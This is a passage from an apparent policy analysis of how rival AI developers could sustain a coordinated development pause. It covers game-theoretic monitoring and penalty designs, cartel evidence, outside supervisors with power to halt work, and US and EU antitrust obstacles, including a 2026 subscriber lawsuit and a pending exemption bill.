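| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 18.9 the window falls to 6.9 months, and cooperation is worth no more than the 1.0 each country would get from racing. By month 24, monitoring that deters cheating would leave each with only 0.70. The agreement is then no longer self-enforcing, even though nobody has broken it and the gap between the countries' models has not changed.

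If monitoring costs half as much, the critical window falls to about 3.4 months and cooperation can last until month 31.8. The later date is set by the planned length of the pause, which Gan assumes is 36 months. After that date, a cheater would not have time to catch up before the leader restarted on schedule. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement cannot start, because even a 12-month window is too short.

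Slow decisions also shorten the window for cooperation. If the leader needs a month to restart after a finding, cooperation lasts only to month 14.8, and if it needs two months, to month 10.9. Cooperation also ends at month 10.9 if computing power doubles every three months instead of six. The members could extend the window by limiting how many chips they add. In the model, a complete freeze on computing power would keep the window from closing, although in practice better algorithms could still shorten it.

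A fixed deadline for detecting a breakout will not work for long, because a follower needs less time to catch up as the pause goes on. A one-year deadline is just enough at the start. But a follower that starts cheating in month 12 needs only 8.6 months to catch up, so inspectors who detect it ten months later would meet the deadline and still be too late. The agreement should therefore require faster detection as the pause goes on, or schedule an earlier restart.

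Gan also considers an agreement with joint safety research, which commits the follower to do as much of it as the leader. In the illustration, this cuts the chance of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, which raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so cooperation can last to month 25.5. The improvement disappears if verifying the safety work raises the price of monitoring by more than 27%.

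Gan chose the payoffs and the price of monitoring for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts, and they change a great deal with the assumed danger. In Gan's simulations, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, compared with 2.3% for the full joint pause. With those risks in the payoffs, the leader would rather keep waiting than join the race, and the follower knows it, so the threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research. Cooperation can then last only until month 10.4. If full-speed development is much safer, with a 25% chance of catastrophe, the threat is believable immediately. But there is less to gain from cooperation, which can last only 0.1 months at the usual price of monitoring and 5.3 months at half that price.

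The game also treats a country as having lost its position once its rival overtakes its paused models. In the main simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader during the pause, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes the takeoff period first. If all that matters is who finishes first, that breakout would gain the follower nothing and there would be no need to deter it.

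### Rivals of nearly equal strength

In the main example, the leader has a large advantage. Its follower is six months behind and makes most of its progress by learning from the leader. Competing companies in one country are likely to be much more alike, and the same game is less favorable to them.

| Relationship between the rivals | Window at the start, in months | Findings needed a month | How long cooperation can last |
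|---|---|---|---|
| Six months behind, mostly learning from the leader | 12.0 | 0.032 | 18.9 months |
| Six months behind, keeping pace through its own research | 6.0 | 0.064 | It cannot start |
| Six months behind, with as much computing power as the leader | 4.4 | 0.087 | It cannot start |
| Equal, if a 9-month lead is decisive | 9.0 | 0.043 | 5.7 months |
| Equal, if a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | 0.032 | 12.4 months |

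Deterring a follower that has as much computing power as the leader would take about 0.087 findings a month, but the parties would pay for only 0.056. The price of monitoring would have to fall by a little over a third before they could begin cooperating. At half the usual price they could begin, but by Gan's formula cooperation would last only about five months.

When two rivals are exactly level, either can move ahead as soon as it cheats, so no amount of monitoring can protect a position that depends on staying level. Gan therefore asks how large a lead would be decisive. If a six-month lead is decisive, as it would be for a company that would lose most of its customers to a rival that far ahead, the agreement cannot start at the usual price. A company that could survive being a year behind has more time to respond.

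Companies differ from countries in other ways that could make a finding much cheaper than Gan assumes. They cannot easily hide a data centre from their own government, and their employees can report a breach or move to a competitor. Some already have evaluators on their premises. But monitoring is also worth less to companies if they count only lost profits as the harm from a disaster, as they do in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

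Another option is to keep pauses short. If a pause lasts four months, a follower that needs 4.4 months to overtake the leader cannot do so before everyone restarts. The members could then check one another thoroughly before agreeing to another pause. A cheater would still have gained ground, so short pauses limit the damage from a breach without removing the temptation to cheat. Each renewal would also start with more computing power and a shorter window.

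### Who pays

Current arrangements avoid some conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing power, equipment and workspace. Anthropic thinks evaluators should not own shares in the companies they assess. An agreement among rivals would need more money for longer, and a common fund would be better than each company paying its own inspector. If five companies each inspected the other four, they would need 20 sets of inspections, while a shared assessor would need only five.

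Splitting the cost of monitoring equally can cause trouble, because the party that gains least from cooperation then limits how much monitoring everyone can have. Suppose the leader in Gan's game would win 55% of strategic control in an open race instead of half. The follower then gains less from cooperation and more from a breakout, and cooperation lasts only to month 10.8. Shifting some of the cost from the follower to the leader would extend it only to about month 12, because most of the problem is the follower's greater temptation to cheat, which paying less does not remove.

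In Gan's game each country pays once, in advance. Continuing fees create a further difficulty. In the five-developer example, suppose the monthly discount factor is 0.95 and everyone races forever once a cheater is found. If checking is free, a 5.3% chance of detection each month is enough to deter cheating. If checking costs each developer 1 a month, half its gain from the agreement, the necessary chance doubles to 10.5%. At a fee of 1.5, it is 21%. Expensive checks make the agreement less valuable, so the threat of losing it deters less and the checks have to be more likely to catch a cheater.

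### When an alarm may be false

In Gan's game, inspectors never accuse an honest country, but real evidence will be less clear. A jump in electricity use could come from a secret training run or from new customers, and METR's experience at Anthropic shows that experts can be unsure what they have seen even with close access.

Economists studied this problem in cartels. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) considers firms that agree to limit their output to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce, so a low price may mean that someone has cheated or that demand has fallen. Whenever the price drops below a set level, the firms all compete for a fixed number of periods and then go back to limiting output.

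When the rule works, no firm has a reason to cheat. Every price war therefore follows a fall in demand, and the firms know that nobody cheated. They still have to go through with the price war, because if they excused low prices, each firm could cheat and blame weak demand.

The same logic applies to the five developers. Suppose that an assessor raises an alarm in a given month with probability *d* if one developer is cheating and *f* if all are honest. After an alarm, everyone races for *T* months and then returns to restraint. While restraint lasts, the agreement is worth

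*V* = 2/(1 − *δ* + *δf*(1 − *δ*ᵀ))

to each developer. A month of cheating gains 2 but raises the chance of an alarm from *f* to *d*, and an alarm costs *δ*(1 − *δ*ᵀ)*V*. Honesty is therefore at least as good when

*δ*(1 − *δ*ᵀ)(*d* − 2*f*) ≥ 1 − *δ*.

The left side is positive only if *d* is more than twice *f*. In other words, an alarm has to be more than twice as likely when someone is cheating, or no period of racing, however long, will deter it. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a 50% chance of catching a cheater each month, the results are:

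| Chance of a false alarm each month | Shortest period of racing that deters cheating | Value of the agreement, as a steady monthly payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 months | 2.00 |
| 5% | 3 months | 1.76 |
| 10% | 4 months | 1.48 |
| 20% | 15 months | 0.66 |
| 23% or more | None is long enough | 0 |

At a false-alarm rate of 10%, five honest developers would abandon restraint about once every ten months and race for four months each time. With dangerous technology, each period of racing could end in disaster. A penalty milder than racing would make false alarms less harmful, provided it still deterred cheating.

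A more sensitive test can make the agreement less valuable. If it raises the chance of catching a cheater from 50% to 70% but also raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20%, the agreement's value falls from 1.76 to 1.17. Requiring a second test to confirm the first is often better. A single test that catches 70% of cheaters and falsely accuses honest developers 10% of the time gives the agreement a value of 1.57. If two independent tests of this kind must both raise an alarm, they catch only 49% of cheaters, but the false-alarm rate falls to 1% and the value rises to 1.95. The second assessor in the sample clause could provide this benefit, though much less of it if both assessors relied on the same company records.

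Members would need to estimate both error rates before choosing a rule. To do so, they could let a trusted team hide harmless test projects in their data centres, along with innocent work that looks suspicious. If evaluators found two out of ten hidden projects within six months, their detection rate would be about 0.037 a month for each project. In Gan's game, that would deter a rival that needed at least 10.3 months to catch up, but members would need more than twice that rate to deter one that could catch up in 4.4 months.

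## Responding to a breach

When an assessor confirms a breach, the members need a response that makes the cheater lose at least as much as it gained. They also have to want to carry it out after a breach, because a developer that expects its rivals to back down has no reason to fear even a harsh penalty.

### How long to suspend restraint

The members can respond to a breach by racing for a while and then returning to the agreement. If the five developers learn of the breach after one period, the cheater has by then gained 2, because it got 4 instead of 2. It then loses 2 in each period in which everyone races, because it gets 0 instead of 2. One period of racing is not quite enough to deter it, because the loss comes later than the gain. Two periods are enough if *δ* + *δ*² ≥ 1, which requires a discount factor *δ* of at least 0.62. Three periods lower the minimum to 0.54 and a permanent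 return to racing lowers it to 0.50, so a very long suspension adds little deterrence.

A breach that stays hidden for longer earns the cheater more, and the suspension has to grow faster than the delay. At a monthly discount factor of 0.95:

| Months before the others find out | Shortest suspension that deters cheating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 months |
| 3 | 4 months |
| 6 | 9 months |
| 12 | 38 months |
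| 14 or more | None is long enough |

Punishing a breach is especially difficult in AI because members do it by racing, which endangers them as much as the cheater. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if safety advances half as fast as capabilities do in a race, firms that race for two months from the safety threshold must then pause for two more before safety catches up. A two-month punishment therefore exposes everyone to four months of danger. The danger also depends on where the race resumes. Plan A, as Gan describes it, would pause development in 2035 at the level of top human experts and restart in 2040. If members suspended that pause to punish a cheater, they would be racing with models as capable as those experts.

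### Why the others may forgive the cheater

After a breach, all five developers would be better off returning to restraint immediately than punishing the cheater, and the cheater only has to point this out. If the other four agree, the cheater keeps its gain, and a developer that expects them to agree will cheat. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, doubt that threats of punishment deter anyone when the players can talk. They argue that players who believe they can cooperate will not give that up just because one of them once cheated.

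They propose a punishment that benefits the player imposing it. They call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if it never puts the players in a position when all of them would prefer another position the same equilibrium allows. In their two-player prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual cheating gives each 0. A player that cheats alone gets 3 and leaves the other with −1. After a breach, the offender cooperates for one period while the other player cheats. The offender gets −1 and the other player gets 3, which is more than the 2 it would get by forgiving. The offender accepts this because refusing would give it 0 now and the same punishment next period.

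This works at any discount factor of at least one third, which is also the minimum for a permanent return to cheating. In this example, then, the punishment becomes believable without becoming weaker. (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on “Renegotiation in repeated games”*, found a mistake in the general proof and supplied a correct one with slightly more demanding conditions, but the example holds up without the general proof.)

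For an AI developer, penance would mean holding back more than the agreement requires while its rivals catch up with its secret gains. A company that had secretly trained a better model might have to stop all capability research until the others had models as good. Letting rivals catch up adds no danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because the hazard depends only on the most capable firm and the rivals never pass the offender. It would add danger if each developer's work carried a separate risk. The penance should stop once the others are level. Fernández Domingos and Han conclude from their experiment that falling behind drives unsafe development, so a penalty that left the offender far behind might make it more reckless.

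Penance works less well with five developers. As in the similar punishment that Barrett studied, the four who race get only 1 each, less than the 2 they would get by forgiving. Having fewer of them race reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it. The four would get 8 in total by forgiving. If one races and the other three hold back along with the offender, the racer gets 4 and the three get 1 each, for a total of 7. The total is 6 if two race and 5 if three do. However they take turns, the four lose by punishing unless the offender pays them.

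Farrell and Maskin also doubt that their concept suits games with more than two players, because some of the players could make a separate deal. An offender might offer one rival its secret results in return for a vote to forgive. The members could make that harder by requiring everyone's consent to waive a penalty. Farrell and Maskin describe work by the economist de Marzo in which the original agreement stays in force and any player can insist on returning to it.

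### Taking the money in advance

A deposit penalizes the offender without anyone having to race. Before the limits take effect, each developer gives a sum to a neutral holder, who passes it to the other four if the assessor confirms a breach. Suppose no suspension follows, and the assessor catches a cheater with probability *q* each month. A developer that cheats until it is caught gains 2 a month for an expected 1/*q* months, or 2/*q* in total. Ignoring discounting, the deposit must therefore be at least 2/*q*, which is 4 if *q* is 50% and 20 if it is 10%.

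Paying in advance matters because an offender could otherwise refuse to pay, and the other four would be back to threatening a race. If the holder already has a deposit of 4, each of the four would forgo 1 by forgiving the breach. The prospect of receiving that share also gives them a reason to allege breaches, so the assessor, not the members, should decide whether one occurred. False alarms waste less than they do under a suspension, because the money passes from one honest developer to the others.

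Deposits are expensive to hold. At a monthly discount factor of 0.95, a deposit of 20 that earns no interest costs a developer 1 a month, half of what the developer gains from the agreement. If the chance of detection is below 5% a month, a deposit large enough to deter a breach costs more than the agreement is worth. A deposit also deters a breach only if the breach ends when the assessor finds it. A developer that forfeits its deposit and keeps racing has no deposit left to lose, so the agreement needs another way to make it stop and pay in a new one. No realistic deposit will deter a developer that expects its breach to win the race outright.

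### What happens when rivals can slow each other down

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models sanctions that slow the offender. Two teams race for a prize worth far more than anything they earn along the way. In each round, a team either takes safety precautions, at a cost, or skips them and, in the main example, moves 1.5 times as fast. A team that wins by skipping precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything. Teams tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

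If the chance of disaster is below 33%, two reckless teams do better than two careful ones, because the extra speed outweighs the risk. Above 78%, teams become careful without any sanctions. Between 33% and 78%, all teams would do better if they were careful, but recklessness spreads. Copying the rival's last move does not help, because a one-round head start is enough to win the prize.

Han and colleagues then added teams that take precautions and punish a reckless rival by slowing it down, which also slows their own progress. In practice, a company might report the rival to the authorities or refuse to work with it. If the sanction is strong enough to halt both teams, punishers can displace reckless teams throughout the middle range, even though they lose as much speed as the teams they punish.

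When the danger is low in this model, sanctions that are effective and easy to impose do harm by suppressing fast development that would have left all the teams better off. Rewards for careful teams, such as sharing knowledge or staff, avoid that harm but usually do less to stop recklessness when the risk is in the middle range. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards while nobody knows how large the risk is, and sanctions once it is clearly high.

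Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, looked for an approach that doesn't require knowing the risk. Before a race, each team may offer to commit to precautions, and the commitment binds only if both do. Teams face sanctions for breaking a commitment but not for openly refusing to make one. When risk was low, teams that openly refused to commit came to dominate. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, the most successful teams committed, kept their word and punished those that did not. Sanctions by an outside institution produced similar results.

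The commitments helped even when punishing a rival greatly set back the punisher. A team willing to commit skips precautions if its rival refuses to commit, so a team that refuses can't exploit a careful rival. Conditional restraint agreements rely on the same condition. Effective punishment that did little to set back the punisher still mattered, because without it some teams made commitments and broke them.

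The warning about harmful sanctions depends partly on an assumption in both models that a disaster hurts only the reckless winner, which is why a 30% chance of one can count as acceptable. If a disaster also hurt rivals and the public, sanctions would become worthwhile at a much lower level of risk. Punishing only those who signed would still have an advantage, because that advantage comes from letting developers choose whether to accept the penalty.

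### What cartels show about restraint among firms

Price-fixing cartels provide evidence of how real companies behave when each could gain by cheating and no court will enforce the deal. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) examines 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of seven. Just under a tenth lasted two years or less.

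Almost 80% of the cartels ended with action by antitrust authorities. Cheating was the main reason for the end of only six, and in many others members cheated for years without ending the cartel. The 80% figure somewhat overstates the authorities' role, because they offer leniency to firms that confess. Shell, for example, reported a wax cartel in March 2005, a month after its members had failed to agree on prices. Some cartels also lost control of the market to producers outside the cartel. Chinese producers' share of the world market for vitamin B6 rose from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and the cartel gave up.

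A third of the cartels had agreed in advance how to compensate members whose sales fell short. In the vitamin A cartel, a company that sold more than its quota had to slow its sales, and if it was still well ahead at the end of the year, it bought vitamins from the others. Cartels with such schemes were significantly less likely to collapse on their own. The 19% that punished members after a violation were more likely to collapse. "Cartels that have to punish are not stable cartels," Levenstein and Suslow conclude. The punishment may not have caused the collapse, since members often punished one another when they already disagreed about the terms.

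The compensation schemes resemble Farrell and Maskin's penance, because the offender gives up something that the others receive. AI developers could copy them for small overruns. A company that used too much computing power for capability research one quarter would use correspondingly less the next, and its rivals could use what it gave up.

Cartels also tended to break up when a member earned too little to cover its interest payments. Market interest rates had no clear effect in this sample, but Levenstein and Suslow, in *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, found that high real rates made break-ups more likely among more than 500 American cartels prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. The findings on interest payments and high real rates both fit the theory that impatient firms are less likely to keep agreements. An AI agreement should therefore require members to disclose financial trouble early.

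All these cartels had been caught. *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* reports that most published estimates put the share of cartels that authorities uncover at 10% to 33%. Nobody knows how long the rest last. Levenstein and Suslow suspect that very short-lived cartels escape notice, which would make their figure for average duration too high.

Safety agreements also differ from cartels in that a cartel raises its members' profits every year, while restraint lowers them in return for a reduction in danger that does not appear in their accounts. A cartel that overlooks a little cheating loses some sales, but a developer that cheats on a safety agreement may gain a permanent technical lead. On the other hand, a safety agreement can operate openly, with outside inspectors and written penalties, if competition law allows them. The cartel evidence makes it plausible that rivals can restrain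 themselves for years without a court, but it is much weaker evidence that they would do so when restraint lowers their profits.

### Comparing the penalties

| Response | When the offender feels it | Added danger | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forfeited deposit | At once | None | Ties up money and cannot end the breach |
| Damages | After a judgment | None | The offender may be unable to pay, or may have won by then |
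| Loss of shared benefits | Gradually | Some, if they include safety research | The benefits may be worth less than racing |
| Public exposure | Within days | Little | Nobody can predict how much it will cost the offender |
| Stop ordered by an outsider | When the outsider acts | None | The offender may leave the agreement or move the work |
| Suspended restraint | As soon as the others race | A great deal | The others may prefer to forgive |

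Damages have to be much larger than a deposit because they arrive late. At a monthly discount factor of 0.95, a company that gains 2 from a breach must face a payment of about 6.8 two years later to be deterred, even if detection is certain. If the chance of detection is 50%, the payment must be about 13.7. The companies most tempted to cheat may also have the least money to pay damages.

Members could also shut an offender out of things they share, such as computing power or commercial data. An offender that keeps racing while the other four hold back gains 2 a month, so the shared benefits must be worth more than that for exclusion alone to deter it. Few groups of competitors share anything so valuable. Withholding safety research would be a mistake, because the offender's models would become more dangerous to everyone.

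Publicizing a breach takes little effort, and the members can do it while they prepare a stronger response. The company that broke the agreement could lose customers and staff. But every other member would also learn that its restraint may be going unrewarded, so the announcement should include the penalty.

### Letting an outsider stop the work

A forfeited deposit takes back the gain from a breach but leaves the offender free to continue. An outsider with the power to intervene can stop the offender but doesn't take back what it has already gained. In the five-developer example, a company stopped after three months has still gained 6, so the stop alone would not deter it. But the stop can prevent a decisive lead, which no deposit can compensate for, and nobody has to race to enforce it. The two responses therefore belong in the same contract.

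*Who Can Say No?* describes what such a contract might contain. A supervisory team would work inside each laboratory, paid from a pooled fund so that no company pays its own supervisors. The team could halt any action on a short, published list: starting a training run above a stated size, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, or letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment. It would first take a concern to a named senior manager, then to the board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The person with the power to halt these actions would not report to the chief executive.

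The contract would also specify what evidence is needed to order a stop and how long the stop lasts. The supervisor could order a short emergency stop, which only the independent body could extend, and the company would have the right to a fast appeal. If anyone overrode a stop, the supervisor would publish the person's name and reasons. The stops would take effect only once a set number of laboratories had signed.

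Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house did something similar. It inspected any member rumoured to be in trouble and published its findings. A bank that did badly could be suspended or expelled, and expulsion hurt because banks needed the clearing house. AI developers don't depend on any such body, and the proposal concedes that a company facing a costly stop could withdraw, restructure or move the work to another country. It suggests that cloud providers, insurers, investors and customers make supervision a condition of doing business, so that leaving would be expensive. This would be more effective against companies that rent their computing power than against those that own it.

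A more forceful version would build the power to halt development into the hardware. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes proposals in which each signatory holds a key to the others' AI infrastructure and could halt development by withholding it. The paper itself assumes that no such system exists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have states start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, which leave the offender's computers running in the meantime. Withholding a key would work faster, but if companies held the keys, any of them could halt a competitor for commercial reasons. An independent keyholder would be safer, though thieves would have reason to target it and governments would have reason to pressure it.

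An outside supervisor may also fail to use its power. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and used many of them, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed in 2023. *Who Can Say No?* therefore proposes that the supervisor record its decisions not to act so that others can review them. The contract must cover a developer that ignores a stop or leaves to avoid one. Under the simplest rule, that developer loses its deposit at once and the other members are free to relax their own limits. They may choose not to, since racing would endanger them too, but the offender could no longer count on their restraint.

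## Keeping the agreement within competition law

A deposit or an agreed stop works only if the contract that creates it is lawful. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) aims to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less. Developers that agree to slow down are agreeing to compete less, even if their only motive is safety.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, and condemn them without considering any justification. These include price fixing and output restrictions, in which competitors agree to limit what they produce, develop or sell. Felstead points out that a coordinated pause has the form of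 an output restriction.

The developers could ask for an exception. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football because teams have to agree on some rules to play at all. AI companies can sell models without a pact, so that argument is weak for them. They could argue more plausibly that judges have too little experience of safety pauses to condemn such pauses outright.

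A pause might be unlawful even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to poor work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, since the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not their customers. But a badly designed bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer, so the cases differ mainly in scale.

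Even if the federal government declined to prosecute, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue, and a private plaintiff that won would get three times its losses.

### Why a stronger agreement is easier to attack

A plaintiff under Section 1 has to prove that an agreement exists. Felstead observes that the features that make a pause effective (commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defection) also establish that there is an agreement and what its terms are. The one-paragraph sample clause for the five developers would give a plaintiff most of the case.

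Courts have refused to treat tacit coordination, in which companies merely watch and match one another, as a violation. Developers could therefore, in theory, restrain themselves without a contract, since a grim trigger works whenever each developer expects the others to follow it. But five companies would struggle to settle on the same trigger, limits and assessor without discussing them.

In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) assessed the four versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed. The table's last column adds how well each version would hold.

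| Design | What connects the developers | Antitrust exposure | How well it would hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate voluntary pauses | Public pressure only | Little | Poorly, because each can resume when it likes |
| Separate contracts with a common auditor | One developer's failed test stops the others | Considerable, with an arguable defence | Fairly well, if the contracts include penalties |
| Formal pact | A promise to one another | Very high, possibly illegal per se | Fairly well, if the members would carry out the penalties |
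| Legal duty | A statute or regulation | None for complying | Well, but only where the law applies |

The common auditor gives the developers limited legal protection, because US courts can treat separate contracts with one intermediary as a single agreement among competitors if each signed on the understanding that the others would too. A participation threshold puts that understanding in writing. Felstead suggests that an independent auditor and objective tests that leave no room for discretion could support an argument for judging the agreement under the rule of reason. But an auditor without discretion could not deal with a danger the tests had missed, so the developers would give up some safety for a better legal defence.

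OpenAI's charter shows how easily a company can cross the line between acting alone and making an agreement. In its "Assist Clause", OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start assisting it if that project comes close to building AGI first. Under Felstead's analysis, OpenAI would not be making an agreement if it decided alone to stop competing. But assisting the other project would presumably require that project's consent, and the arrangement might then count as an illegal restriction of output.

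Legal risk also weakens the incentive to comply. Suppose each developer gains 2 a month from the agreement, but each month of joint restraint adds 1 to its expected legal costs. Like the monthly checking fee of 1 in the earlier example, this doubles the chance of detection needed to deter cheating. If expected legal costs reach 2 a month, no developer gains by signing.

### The position in Europe

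An American exemption would not protect the developers in the European Union. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, explain that EU competition law can apply to any foreign company with customers in the EU. A breach can bring a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, and private claims can be larger.

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and its list of examples includes agreements that limit technical development. The Article also covers "concerted practices", meaning coordination that stops short of an agreement. Companies that slowed down together after exchanging public signals might therefore be at greater legal risk in Europe than in the United States.

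Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that meets four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain only indispensable restrictions, and not allow the parties to eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. Developers could argue that safer AI is a form of progress and that nobody can achieve it without a joint pause. The last condition is harder to meet, because an agreement that includes every frontier developer is the most useful for safety but leaves no frontier developer outside to compete. The members would have a better case if they kept competing on price and on products built from existing models.

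Hua and Belfield examined 14 forms of cooperation, including information exchange, standard setting and the Assist Clause, and concluded that structuring them carefully should avoid serious problems. This is encouraging for the checks an agreement needs, but it is weaker support for a joint limit on development, which restricts competition much more directly than a shared safety standard does.

### The dispute over an exemption

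In his September essay, Amodei wrote that it would help if the US government mediated talks between the companies "or at least" enabled them. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported that Amodei did not think the government needed to take part. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reported that Amodei did think certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver.

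OpenAI also wanted Congress to clarify whether a coordinated slowdown could break the law, according to Abdullahi's *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law* (2026). But Altman said the company did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption before addressing AI safety, ABC News reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Stan.

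Altman's position is reasonable for safety work that leaves each company free to develop at its own speed. Relying on it for a joint limit on pace would be much riskier.

Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September (*Buist v. Anthropic*). They allege that the companies agreed to slow improvements to their competing products, which would make subscriptions less valuable. The complaint contains no internal documents. It describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", treating Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' supportive replies as acceptance. Stan notes that the complaint also presents the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and the decision to proceed without one as evidence of intent.

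Praising a rival's essay is much weaker evidence of an agreement than signing a contract, and no court has yet endorsed the plaintiffs' theory. But the case shows that developers can be sued over an exchange of public promises, well before they have an agreement that could hold. According to Huamani, the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own.

Others think the companies want an exemption for commercial reasons. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department. Speaking personally, he said that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption were seeking barriers to entry that would protect them from challengers (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported a similar reaction from the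 administration after companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks that companies could use until Washington provides real leadership.

The suspicion is fair, because a joint slowdown could save developers a lot of money on computing power and keep their current products competitive for longer, even if AI posed no danger. The terms developers will accept are therefore better evidence of their motives than their enthusiasm for a slowdown is. Companies that mainly want safety should be willing to use the freed computing power for safety research, admit newcomers on equal terms and let an outsider decide when the limits end. A company that mainly wants to protect its position would resist at least some of those terms.

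Most of the antitrust specialists quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption, though many would welcome guidance from the enforcement agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another argued that the agencies lack the expertise to weigh safety against competition, and that *Professional Engineers* arguably bars them from doing so. A third preferred regulation, saying the major developers had already shown they lack the incentive to keep AI safe.

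### Where the agencies and Congress stand

The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, saw some hope of replacements because Ferguson, then a commissioner, had voted against the withdrawal. The agencies have since opened a joint inquiry, and several organisations asked them to address AI safety. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), the agencies had issued no guidance on AI security risks by early August. The Chamber's experts were still asking for guidance in November.

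Guidance from the antitrust agencies would help, but it would not bind private plaintiffs or states. The same problem arose with cybersecurity. In 2014 the agencies announced that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about threats, but companies remained uncertain until Congress passed an exemption 20 months later.

A similar bill for AI is before Congress. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) on 23 July, and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides lead it in the House. Schiff's office lists Google among the supporters in its *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026). Latta's earlier *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* would have protected exchanges of information for coordinating a delay. The July bill goes further and expressly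 protects agreements to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI.

The protection applies only if the agreement addresses a listed risk, such as help with biological weapons, loss of human control or dangerous self-improvement. Before any delay begins, the companies must give the Justice Department written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. If someone sues, the companies must prove that they acted in good faith and that any aim other than addressing the risk was at most an insubstantial part of their purpose.

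The sample clause would need changes to fit the bill's terms. It raises the limits if an outsider is about to overtake the members, and a plaintiff could argue that this protects their market share. The members could defend this provision more easily if it applied only to Chinese developers, because the bill lists dangerous AI development by China among its risks. They could give notice of every listed test when they signed, but an unforeseen incident might require a new notice before they could pause.

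The bill would also let the attorney general ask a court to stop an agreement that is reasonably likely to increase the listed risks overall. An administration that thought a slowdown would help China could try to use that power even against companies acting in good faith.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* records its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* listed no action beyond its introduction as of late July. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill. Congress had not enacted an exemption when the subscribers sued in September.

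### What developers can do without new law

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. The legally safest step is for each developer to decide alone when it will pause, based on tests of its own models. It can also invite outside evaluators and let them publish their findings. Rivals then learn how fast it is moving without the companies making any promises to each other.

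Joint safety research and testing carry more risk but are usually defensible under the rule of reason. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that standard for qualifying research ventures and can limit damages to actual loss. Felstead warns that the Act excludes agreements to restrict output, so a company could rely on it when developing a shared test for dangerous capabilities, but not when promising a rival that it will stop if a model fails that test.

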